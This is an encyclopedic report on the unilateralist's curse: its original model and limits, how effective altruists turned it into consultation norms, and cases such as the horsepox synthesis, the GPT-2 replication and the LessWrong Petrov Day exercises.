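# The Unilateralist's Curse as a Norm in Effective Altruism and Longtermism

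## The argument and the limits its authors set (2012–2016)

The unilateralist's curse is an argument about groups of well-meaning people in which each member can take the same risky step alone. If each relies on private judgment, the group takes harmful steps too often, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Three researchers at the University of Oxford named the argument and worked out its mathematics in the early 2010s. It has since become a working rule in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and among longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The rule, or consultation norm, is to ask informed peers before starting a risky project or sharing a dangerous idea, and to hold back if enough of them expect serious harm.

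Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, was a research fellow there, and Thomas Douglas is a moral philosopher who first trained in medicine. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a mathematical addendum from the same institute, cited their paper as still in preparation. They released a working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), and the journal *Social Epistemology* published the final version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), in January 2016. Both versions use the same model, but the three concede rather more in the working paper.

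### Why the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom and colleagues' leading example is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing could help people build defences, but it could also give someone a weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The majority could not prevent this because secrecy required everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which any one member can undertake (or block) the initiative whatever the others think.

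They also give historical cases. In 1979 staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the four governments thought to know the secret had each kept it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The authors think it may be too soon to judge the magazine's decision, but they treat the rabbits as a clear failure. The rabbit case is weaker evidence for the curse than it looks, because the fact that many people could have imported rabbits doesn't show that many had considered it and decided against it.

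The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auction theory. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, suggests demonstrating it by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The students' average guess at the contents may be about right, but the student who overestimates most wins and tends to overpay. In the unilateralist's curse, the agents want to benefit everyone rather than themselves, but the selection works the same way.

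The model itself is small. Suppose N agents consider the same initiative, whose true value for the common good is V*. Nobody observes V*. Each agent sees V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. A naive agent acts whenever their own estimate comes out positive. An agent therefore stays put only if their error falls below −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N stay put with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

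1 − F(−V*)^N.

If an initiative's true value is V* = −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The chance rises even though each agent's judgment is as good as the lone agent's, because a larger group produces more estimates and the highest one determines whether the initiative goes ahead.

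Five naive agents will launch a mildly bad initiative (V* = −0.5) about 84% of the time, and even a much worse one (V* = −2) about 11% of the time. They almost never miss a good one, because all five would have to underestimate its value enough to reject it. At V* = 1, this happens about once in ten thousand cases.

Each agent wants only the common good and is as likely to guess an action's value too low as too high. The group is still biased toward acting, because one "yes" is enough. Bostrom and colleagues describe this result as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century finding that a large group of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, will tend to reach the right answer together. The middle of a large group's judgments is reliable, but the extremes are not, and a single extreme judgment can lead to action. The problem can arise even when the action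 is reversible, although it is milder when others can undo the damage.

The figures depend on agents making independent errors. If ten agents have all read the same misleading report, they will tend to make the same mistake, so ten are not much more dangerous than one. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues accept that real agents will often share information, start from different assumptions and not know how many others are in their position.

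With the sign reversed, the same arithmetic covers the spoiler case, in which any one member of a group can block an initiative. The paper's example is a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if every object in the world sheds a tear for him, and one giantess refuses. The published version adds the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. If five agents each have a veto over a good initiative (V* = 1), they will block it 58% of the time. A rule that gives every cautious peer a veto therefore replaces one version of the curse with the other.

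### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. It holds that an agent in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act (or block) alone, by the amount that would cancel the group's bias if everyone did the same. This is much weaker than a ban on acting alone, because the aim is for the group to take such steps neither too often nor too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this.

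The most obvious remedy is for the people concerned to share their data and reasoning and see whether they still disagree. They may, even if they all know the same facts. Talking is also slow, and the people concerned may be unable to identify one another. It can also create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The scientists in the HIV example can't consult widely without releasing the information they are worried about.

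A second way to counter the curse requires no communication. A careful bidder in an auction estimates what the item is worth given that everyone else bid less, and lowers the bid accordingly. Likewise, an agent can estimate what an initiative is worth given that everyone else considered it and declined. In the paper's worked example, the true values of initiatives vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, as do the errors in agents' estimates. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to about 1.

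That is a lot of extra caution for a small group, but it blocks few good initiatives. With four agents and a bad initiative at V* = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9%. For a good initiative at V* = 1, the chance drops only from almost 100% to 94%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in real life, where values are rarely precise numbers and nobody knows the distributions.

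Their third way asks less of people's reasoning and more of their restraint. Agents keep their own opinion of the initiative but let the group decide whether to act on it; the slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person will do. The authors show that even "let the tallest person decide" removes the bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism, though they don't expect anyone to adopt it. They put forward three more serious candidates:

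- defer to existing laws, customs or institutions, where universal deference to them would lift the curse;
- press for a majority vote among those able to take the step, and abide by the result;
- where no vote is possible, imagine one, and act only if you expect that a majority would be in favour.

The published version offers a precedent for groups that have no procedure yet. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. Among the rules the paper compares for a group of five, the majority vote comes close to what agents who knew the true value could achieve. The imagined vote is less reliable, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It still helps if the member most eager to act knows that they are the most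 eager.

The authors leave open the harder question of who gets a vote. Counting only those able to act may bias the result, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. It also leaves out others whom the project would affect. But a party that intends to go ahead regardless of the result has a weak claim to a vote.

### The authors' own doubts

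Bostrom and colleagues were unsure that the world would have gone better had people always followed their principle. Much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. In the 2013 version they use Galileo as the test case. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Church and dropped the heliocentric theory, and Bostrom and colleagues call this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation". (A footnote adds that his may not have been a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear that many others could have done what he did.)

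Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, is the more awkward case because he fits the model so well. Many other people had clearance to read the documents, and presumably most of them thought that leaking would do harm, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. "The Unilateralist's Curse" responds by extending the vote to the American public, which might well have favoured disclosure. This works, but if agents may choose whose opinions count, the principle will often support what they already wanted to do.

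They make two further replies in both versions. Mavericks may look better in hindsight than they should, because we remember the ones who turned out to be right. The curse may also have done good in the past, because if scholars were far too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right level of deference.

The second reply also counts against the principle. The 2013 text concludes that people should adopt the principle if the old deference has gone, but that if some of it remains, removing the curse alone "could make things worse". The authors compare this to wearing a smart new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. The 2013 text also raises a separate concern about power. A rule that helps groups hold together helps bad groups too, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could wreck it by walking out.

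The published version omits some of this material, including Galileo, the mafia bosses, the boot and moccasin, and the argument that past mavericks might simply have been lucky. Critics have noticed the cuts, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mentions the missing Galileo. The published version still discusses mavericks in general, Ellsberg, and the question of who counts as a peer. It also keeps a shorter warning about conformity. In their conclusion, Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make a group that already leans against acting alone lean further.

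Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suspect that modern science doesn't lean toward conformity. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they think the curse may be a greater risk than ever. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strongly scientists tend toward either conformity or originality. The case for the principle of conformity in any community therefore depends on whether that community already conforms too much or too little, which the model can't determine.

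Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that society already has defences against the curse in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur with an unpopular idea will probably fail, but the economy is better off when such people try. The curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, where such defences are missing. One of Armstrong's examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, since laboratories developed their usual safety reviews for ordinary risks.

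### What changes if the agents are rational

All the alarming percentages above were calculated for naive agents, who ignore what other people's inaction implies. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a later online post, informal discussions tend to leave out this detail. Its author accepts the original result and asks what fully rational altruists would do if they couldn't communicate.

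In the post's version of the HIV example, a paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist privately receives a signal that is right 75% of the time. If everyone plans to follow their own signal, a scientist with a favourable signal affects the outcome only when nobody else writes the paper, which happens only when everyone else's signal is unfavourable. With three scientists, that means one signal for and two against, so the chance that the paper is good is 25%. With fifteen, it is less than one in a million. A rational scientist would therefore not write the paper, so "everyone follows their own signal" can't be a stable arrangement.

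Universal silence isn't stable either. If the others would keep quiet whatever they had seen, their silence carries no information, and the scientist's own signal is again the best guide available. The solution is to randomise. With fifteen scientists, each wanting the paper written if it is more likely good than harmful, one who has a favourable signal should write it about 15% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated this in a note to the 2013 version, which describes a green light that is right 75% of the time, on which agents should act only sometimes, and less often as their number grows.

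Rational agents do better than naive ones, but still not very well. The table compares four ways for fifteen scientists to decide, under the post's assumptions.

| How the fifteen decide | Chance that they publish a harmful paper | Chance that they fail to publish a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 99% | close to 0% |
| Rational agents who cannot talk | 43% | 18% |
| One person, chosen beforehand, decides | 25% | 25% |
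| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Adding more scientists would not help the second group, whose two error rates settle at about 42% and 19% as it grows. The post adapts this result from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can leave a high risk of both kinds of mistake, and in the HIV case, silence requires unanimity. Overall, the rational group that does not confer is wrong about 30% of the time, slightly more often than one scientist chosen beforehand. Armstrong had allowed for that possibility in 2012, when he remarked that agents might do better if they could take on different roles. The vote does far better than every other option in the table, which is a strong argument for consulting others, even among people who reason perfectly.

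How far the curse applies to real people, then, depends on how naive they are. The evidence from auctions is mixed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. When winning implied that the prize was worth less, people bid 3.78 on average, against about 3.00 for fully rational bidders. When winning had no such implication, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00. They could evidently bid sensibly and still overlook what winning implied. Firms seem to do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of US federal auctions, by Hendricks and colleagues, that found impressively rational bidding. But those firms were spending their own money in a market with known rules, whereas a scientist deciding whether to mention a dangerous discovery at a conference may not even know that others face the same decision.

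## How the idea became advice on starting risky projects (2017 to the present)

The principle of conformity leaves open whom to ask before starting a project and how many objections should stop it. Effective altruists filled in those details over the following years, mostly in articles and talks for people who wanted to start their own projects.

### From irreversible decisions to ordinary projects

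An early step came in March 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, published Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. They were writing about choices facing the movement as a whole, such as allying with a political party, growing large or relaxing its standards of honesty, each of which would be much easier to make than to undo. When a decision is hard to reverse and its value is uncertain, they see good reason to wait or to test it on a small scale first.

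The curse is the last of the thirteen considerations they list. They worry about it most in matters of honesty, because a few people could ruin the whole movement's reputation and nobody could easily restore it. They don't apply it to every irreversible step. For example, they exclude growing the movement, because one organisation probably couldn't do that if the rest resisted.

They also point out that a movement that repeatedly faces the option of taking an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually, provided the chance of doing so never falls below some positive minimum. If the chance is 5% a year, the chance that the movement takes the step within fifty years is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The calculation is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, with years in place of people. Consulting carefully on one occasion doesn't reduce the chance of taking the step on the next.

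Schubert and Garfinkel made the principle of conformity simpler and stricter when they retold it. Bostrom and colleagues wanted agents to hold back just enough to cancel the group's bias, whereas Schubert and Garfinkel describe a code of conduct that makes any member unlikely to act against the group's wishes. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, simplified the principle further for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). In a list of things not to do about threats to humanity's survival, he warns against taking irreversible actions unilaterally and gives the curse as the reason. His examples are radical geoengineering and publishing the smallpox genome. He doesn't explain in the list how to decide when enough people agree.

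By then the advice had also reached people with much smaller plans. In October 2018 Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer gave a talk on projects that backfire at EA Global, the movement's main conference series. Dalton gave the curse and regression to the mean as two general reasons to expect a project's less obvious effects to be bad on balance. Regression to the mean was a reason because Dalton thought the movement was doing unusually well, so a random disturbance was more likely to harm it than help it.

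Vollmer recommended countering the curse by talking to the others who had considered the step. Dalton preferred a majority vote to a unanimous one, because requiring unanimity would mean "not doing enough things". He also thought that projects that have to raise money and hire staff are already partly checked, because donors and recruits must judge the idea too. Vollmer replied that this check fails when the founder is charismatic enough to win support for a bad idea.

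Much of the talk was about how to ask for feedback. Dalton suggested writing a one-page summary so that busy people could respond quickly, and said people could take a week or two to get over a bad review. Vollmer admitted to collecting a lot of feedback and then carrying on with the original plan. Both speakers insisted that they weren't telling people to avoid new projects, which can build skills and help the rest of the movement learn what works.

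### The 80,000 Hours rule

The most detailed version of the norm is in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. *Accidental harm*, a page on the movement's online discussion site, the EA Forum, credits the article to Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel and dates it to 16 October 2018, a few days before Dalton and Vollmer's talk.

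80,000 Hours has since revised the article. Its announcement from that month, *New article*, already mentions six ways of doing accidental harm and calls fields such as reducing extinction risk "fragile". Two passages must have been added later. One discusses the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had said he was earning money to give it away, and mentions the fraud charges of December 2022. The other makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19. The rule on consultation may also have changed since 2018, so the wording below comes from the current text.

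According to 80,000 Hours, a field is fragile if it has no settled reputation or direction, if people working in it can't tell whether they are succeeding, or if experts disagree about the nature of the problem. It is more fragile if opponents could use one group's mistake to discredit everyone, or if the work involves information that could do harm if it spread. Global health is relatively safe by these standards, because it is an enormous and respected field where success is often measurable. AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate.

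This contrast, which Dalton and Vollmer also drew, limits the advice considerably. A badly run malaria charity wastes money, but it probably won't put governments off malaria charities in general. A clumsy campaign on AI policy could be the first a minister hears of the subject, and first impressions last, as 80,000 Hours knows from its own history. It once promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate, partly because the idea got easy publicity. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, although it has said several times that it isn't.

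Under the rule, anyone planning a project in a fragile field should discuss the plan with other informed people in the field and, if possible, try to reach a shared view of its value. If "a significant minority" still expects the project to do significant harm, the planner should drop it.

The kind of objection matters as much as the number. Peers who are convinced that a project will do serious harm give a founder a strong reason to stop. Doubts that it will achieve much are a weak reason, especially from peers who haven't thought about it for long, because somebody will always be unenthusiastic. A founder who asks "Is this a good idea?" will therefore collect many objections that shouldn't count. Asking "Do you think this would leave things worse than before?" is closer to what the rule requires.

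The distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because the same article counts some kinds of ineffectiveness as harm. A mediocre project can take staff and donations from a better one, and its existence can discourage a more capable person from starting. 80,000 Hours thinks its own plan to research careers had this effect, delaying similar attempts by others in the movement. On that reasoning, a peer who finds a project unimpressive could fairly call it harmful, and a founder could take any such warning as a mere lack of enthusiasm.

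80,000 Hours also recommends working in a field for at least one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project, and longer in very technical fields. This gives people time to learn and to meet those they should consult under the rule. Someone who can't find the training or the contacts may do better to choose a safer problem. The precautions are meant to grow with the stakes, so a few university events need little vetting, while a campaign to change government policy needs a lot.

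This advice is demanding, and 80,000 Hours predicted in the 2018 announcement, as it still does in the current article, that cautious people, who need the warning least, would take it most to heart. In the current article, it lists discouraging valuable projects among its biggest concerns and regrets that qualified people sometimes spot a gap and then wait for somebody better. The article's own example of Ignaz Semmelweis shows why this worry is reasonable. Semmelweis found in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, but he fell out with his colleagues, and the hospital abandoned the practice. 80,000 Hours uses the story to teach the importance of communicating clearly and getting on with people. But Semmelweis was right and most of the informed peers around him were wrong, so the story also shows the danger of giving such peers a veto.

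### A minority veto and a majority vote

80,000 Hours gives two different thresholds for holding back. Where its article introduces the curse, it recommends holding back if most of the field would disagree, which is close to the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues proposed. In the article's practical steps, disagreement from a significant minority is enough reason to hold back. The difference has a large effect on how many good projects go ahead.

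In an example invented for this report, a founder consults ten peers. Each judges the project independently and has a 20% chance of being wrong about whether it is harmful. On average, a harmful project will draw eight objections and a good one will draw two. The table shows what happens as the number of objections needed to stop a project rises.

| Objections needed to stop the project | Harmful projects stopped | Good projects stopped |
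|---|---|---|
| One | almost 100% | 89% |
| Three | 99.99% | 32% |
| Five | 99.4% | 3% |
| Six | 97% | 0.6% |
| All ten | 11% | almost 0% |

The bottom row shows the unilateralist's curse, and the top row shows the spoiler case. A minority veto at three objections stops nearly every harmful project, but it also stops about a third of the good ones. A majority vote, which needs six, lets through about one harmful project in thirty and stops fewer than one good project in a hundred.

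A founder with exactly three objections also has seven approvals. If harmful and good projects were equally common to begin with, the odds that this one is good are 256 to 1. Stopping would make sense only if a harmful project did more than 256 times as much harm as a good one did good. That may be true of publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus, but it is hard to believe of a new student group or a research newsletter.

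Real consultations are messier, mostly in ways that favour the lower threshold. Peers in a small field read the same things and talk to one another, so seven approvals may amount to two or three independent opinions. Founders may also choose to consult their friends. Some peers will approve out of politeness, but few will predict serious harm unless they mean it. An objector may also know of a specific danger others have missed. A minority veto is therefore reasonable where the worst outcome is very bad and permanent, and 80,000 Hours applies its rule mainly to fragile fields. Applying the same threshold to ordinary projects would block many good ones and prevent very little harm.

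80,000 Hours tells readers to weigh objections by their strength, giving more weight to people with a good record on similar decisions and to those who are confident that the stakes are high. It also distinguishes a person's "impressions", or what seems best to them, from the view they hold after considering what others think. People should keep forming impressions so that the group has judgments to pool, but should base high-stakes actions on the second view. This matches the paper's advice to "comply in action, defy in thought".

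### Finding out why nobody else has acted

The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* page, the movement's reference entry on the subject, sets no threshold. Its edit history shows that it began as a one-sentence definition, to which contributors added examples, a reading list and three remedies. The remedies follow the paper closely, and readers must work out for themselves what to do in a particular case.

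Before starting a risky project, it helps to find out why others haven't. They may think harm is more likely, or care more about the people it would hurt. They may also never have considered the idea, or like it but be busy with something else. Only the first two reasons count against going ahead. Sometimes others can't explain their reasons because they know of an information hazard, and then it is probably wise to trust them.

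Dalton's point that donors act as a check holds for a project with one possible donor, who can refuse. When there are several, a founder can go from one to the next, so the most optimistic donor decides whether the project gets funded. If ten grantmakers each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. Having a single funder would remove this problem but leave every applicant dependent on one set of opinions. Grantmakers can avoid both problems by telling one another which proposals they rejected as harmful and why.

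In policy work, the advice could make some people too cautious and fail to restrain others. By the end of 2019, some researchers in the movement were afraid to make any policy suggestion, and some funders were wary of anything to do with policy. Meanwhile, people with no experience were planning campaigns that could do real damage. The researchers had less to fear than they thought, because politicians hear from many people and ignore nearly all of them. Risk also depends on how someone makes a proposal. Joining a large existing campaign is safer than leading a new one, and in an urgent case, saying nothing may be riskier than speaking up.

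### A new field: advocacy for digital minds

People have since applied the norm to causes that barely existed when Bostrom and colleagues wrote. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an online essay, applies it to campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration for their own sake. The essay dates from 2025 or later, since its author thanks Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model released that year, for copy-editing help.

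In the essay's main example, AI companies announce a new kind of system that is more likely than earlier ones to have morally significant experiences. Ten advocacy organisations must each decide whether to make this a national political issue now or wait for better science. Waiting is the right choice in the example, though not obviously so, because later policies may come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Each organisation judges such cases correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one will act too early.

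The essay's author then supposes that the organisations "red team" their plans, or deliberately search them for flaws. Internal red teaming cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 7%, and scrutiny by outsiders cuts it further to 3%. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake rises to about 48% after the first step and 74% after both. These error rates are assumed, but they show how much a group can gain from modest improvements in judgment. Even after both steps, somebody still acts wrongly about one time in four. A binding majority vote among the ten, with no red teaming, would lead to the mistake less than once in a thousand times, but it would be difficult to get ten independent organisations to accept the result.

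Needing a partner gives only partial protection. The essay includes a case in which no advocate can start an AI rights movement alone but any two can. With the same ten groups and a 10% error rate, the chance that at least two wrongly favour starting is still about 26%. The problem is worse among real organisations because the least reliable and the most risk-tolerant are the most likely to act alone, and they may also carry out the plan badly. People also tend to overrate their own ideas.

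Two of the essay's suggestions, bargaining and delay, go beyond the usual advice to consult others. As an example of bargaining, suppose one organisation wants a mass movement, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would spoil its own. If both prefer quiet technical work to having the two campaigns run at once, they can agree to do that work instead without settling who was right. Delay is an option because many campaigns could start either now or later, and an organisation that would act years before everyone else has some evidence that it is too early. It can keep its plan but wait until closer to when it expects others to act. This gives up much less than the 80,000 Hours rule requires, and it suits cases in which peers object to the timing more than to the idea.

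## The norm in practice: hazardous information and the Petrov Day exercise (2018 to the present)

Publishing dangerous information is the standard case for the consultation norm, because anyone who knows the secret can disclose it and nobody can take it back. The norm is also hardest to follow in this case, since consulting can itself spread the secret, as it could for the HIV scientists. If a researcher consults ten colleagues and each has a 2% chance of letting the secret slip, the chance that it gets out is about 18%, whatever they advise. Consulting only three lowers the risk to about 6% but makes the group's verdict less reliable.

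### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that Tonix, a New York drug company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Seth Lederman, the executive behind the plan, told KPBS (2018) that historical writings about Edward Jenner's original vaccine had drawn him to horsepox.

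Horsepox is harmless to people, but smallpox, its close relative, killed hundreds of millions before a vaccination campaign wiped it out. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw in how science* reports that critics argued the work would make it easier for others to recreate smallpox, to which few people are now immune. Several wrote to journals urging them not to publish the paper. Two journals turned it down, but *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

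A month later, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He warned that if one scientist in a hundred pursues research that should be left alone, the consequences could in theory be unconscionable.

The decision to make the virus fits the model only loosely, for the same reason as the rabbits in Australia: other laboratories may never have considered it. The decision to publish fits better, because one willing journal was enough. If each of three journals had an 80% chance of refusing the paper, there would still be a 49% chance that at least one would accept it. (The two that refused may have had scientific reasons rather than worries about safety.)

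The model leaves out money, which also played a part because Tonix wanted a product. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz found that the case for a horsepox vaccine had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker commercial one. He thought independent experts should have weighed the benefits before the research began.

Noyce and Evans, the two scientists who did the experiments, replied to their critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They accepted that the question of whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine had no simple answer, and thought it reasonable to explore the options while experts disagreed. Under the 80,000 Hours rule, doubts about benefits are a weak reason to stop, but many of the critics expected serious harm.

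*Risky Business*, a commentary from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that American policies on dangerous research would probably not have applied to the horsepox work even if a federally funded team had done it in the United States, because horsepox wasn't on their list of agents. The commentary argues that the debate should come before such research rather than after it.

A late debate does further harm when the subject is an information hazard. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) points out that the published methods led to press coverage that spread the hazard to a much larger audience by spelling out what the methods implied. Critics who object in public can therefore add to the harm they are worried about, and a private letter to an editor is safer. The same article recommends better screening of DNA orders, since the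 existing system doesn't cover most of the firms that make DNA. Screening works even when a laboratory is too optimistic and consults nobody.

### The GPT-2 replication

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Connor Leahy, then a student, built a replication and announced that he would release it. He explained his reasons beforehand in a long essay, which gave people time to argue with him. After talking with others, he changed his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathered quotations and links from the episode for readers to discuss.

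Leahy's tests suggested that his model was weaker than OpenAI's, so releasing it would have had less effect than releasing the original. He still thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and save a good deal of computing power. But whatever the model's quality, he withheld it mainly because he had come to think that AI researchers needed to establish habits of caution before anyone built something truly dangerous, and that releasing his copy would undermine that message.

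This is close to how the norm is supposed to work. Leahy could easily discuss the release with others without giving anything away, because everyone already knew that GPT-2 existed. Waiting did little harm either, since he could release the model later. Some LessWrong commenters were more cynical and suspected that people who announce that their work is too dangerous to release also make it look more important. Others replied that Leahy had published his plan to hear counterarguments, and had then listened to them.

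His restraint did little to keep the technology from spreading. Within about six months of OpenAI's announcement, others had built and released similar models. In late October 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, from the American security think tank CNAS, predicted that the full GPT-2 would come "any day now", and OpenAI released it in November.

The danger also proved less urgent than OpenAI had feared. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20. He linked to an essay in which Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI in 2019, reconsidered the decision. Clark compared it to a problem in financial trading, where people can correctly predict what will happen but get the timing badly wrong.

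Any lasting benefit must therefore have come from the precedent, which is hard to measure. Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, which built and released open language models. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he later founded an AI safety company and became US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI.

### Petrov Day on LessWrong and the EA Forum

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, who might have retaliated. He judged that the alarm was false and reported it as false, and he was right. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed that people mark the date. Small groups began to hold ceremonies, some with a large red button on the table. If anybody pressed it, everyone had to go home in silence.

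In 2019 Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, built a version for the whole site. He emailed personal "launch codes" to 125 users he thought he could trust. Any one of the codes would take down the front page for 24 hours. His announcement cited the unilateralist's curse and gave the released copies of GPT-2 as an example of people going ahead despite disagreement. Nobody used a real code. *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reported that 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 of them then entered codes, but none of the 18 had been sent a real one. Pace hoped that hundreds of people would eventually take part each year and build "a real tradition of not taking unilateralist action".

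That year, one code holder tried to do some good with the button by offering to give up his code for a $1,672 donation to a malaria charity. Two other holders objected, and he withdrew the offer unless somebody could arrange a broader poll. Two objections from a group of 125 is a very low threshold for stopping. One commenter complained that people seemed to be avoiding any unilateral act that others might dislike, which would bias the group towards doing nothing. The commenter thought it would be better to practise working out whether an action still looked good after allowing for the curse, which is much closer to what Bostrom and colleagues had proposed.

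In *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, Pace (2020) announced that he had sent codes to 270 users, many of whom he had never met. Before the first exercise, he had put the chance of losing the front page at 40%. If that was right for the 125 people in that exercise, the same risk per person would give about 67% for 270. The first year's success was a reason for more optimism, but his 20% estimate for the second year made little allowance for the added risk from a larger group.

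The front page went down within hours. Chris Leong, one of the 270, had asked on LessWrong and on Facebook whether he should use his code. Somebody who saw the Facebook post then wrote to him from an account named to look like an administrator's, claiming that the site would go down unless at least five of thirty selected users entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his about seven minutes after the message.

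Leong had in a sense followed the consultation norm, and that was how the attacker found him. Nobody had answered his question on LessWrong by the time he acted. He said afterwards that he had thought of the exercise as a bit of fun and had no idea that others took it so seriously. Pace concluded that people entrusted with destructive powers had to be hard to trick, not just well-intentioned. This failure differs from the one in the model, because Leong thought he was keeping the site up.

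In 2021 the EA Forum joined the exercise. A hundred users of each site received codes that could take down the other site's front page, and the side attacked would have an hour to retaliate. Neither front page was taken down. This result is less impressive because many of the recipients may not have known that they had codes. According to *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), by Ruby of the LessWrong team, 70 of the Forum's hundred recipients opened the email but only 30 of LessWrong's did, perhaps because of spam filters.

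Ruby nevertheless counted the year as a failure, because some of the chosen users had never wanted to take part. Someone who disliked the exercise could press the button and lose friends, or do nothing and look like a willing participant. One code holder argued in *Clarifying the Petrov Day Exercise* that people should choose to join, and that the event should feel less like a game or a social experiment. Aaron Gertler, who ran the Forum's side, called the complaint about consent "unassailable" in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021). One Forum user who treated the exercise as a game had received warnings that she might lose real opportunities if she pressed the button. Gertler didn't expect the Forum to repeat the exercise.

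The organisers were also criticised for imposing a ritual about not acting unilaterally on a community they hadn't consulted. Ruby accepted this as fair, but still thought the team had been right to go ahead in 2019 without asking. Ruby took the lesson of the day to be that people should avoid irreversible and destructive actions on their own authority, and thought a rule against all unilateral action would be "no good". People can easily lose sight of that distinction once their community uses "unilateralist" as a term of blame.

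LessWrong changed the design again in 2022. Users could now act anonymously or opt out, and the right to launch depended on karma, a score based on other users' votes. The required score fell during the day. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) reports that the front page went down after less than three hours because a bug had given launch rights to anyone with a score of exactly zero. The team restored the page and continued the exercise. Someone took it down again with about two and a half hours left, when the required score had dropped to 200 and about 1,500 users could act.

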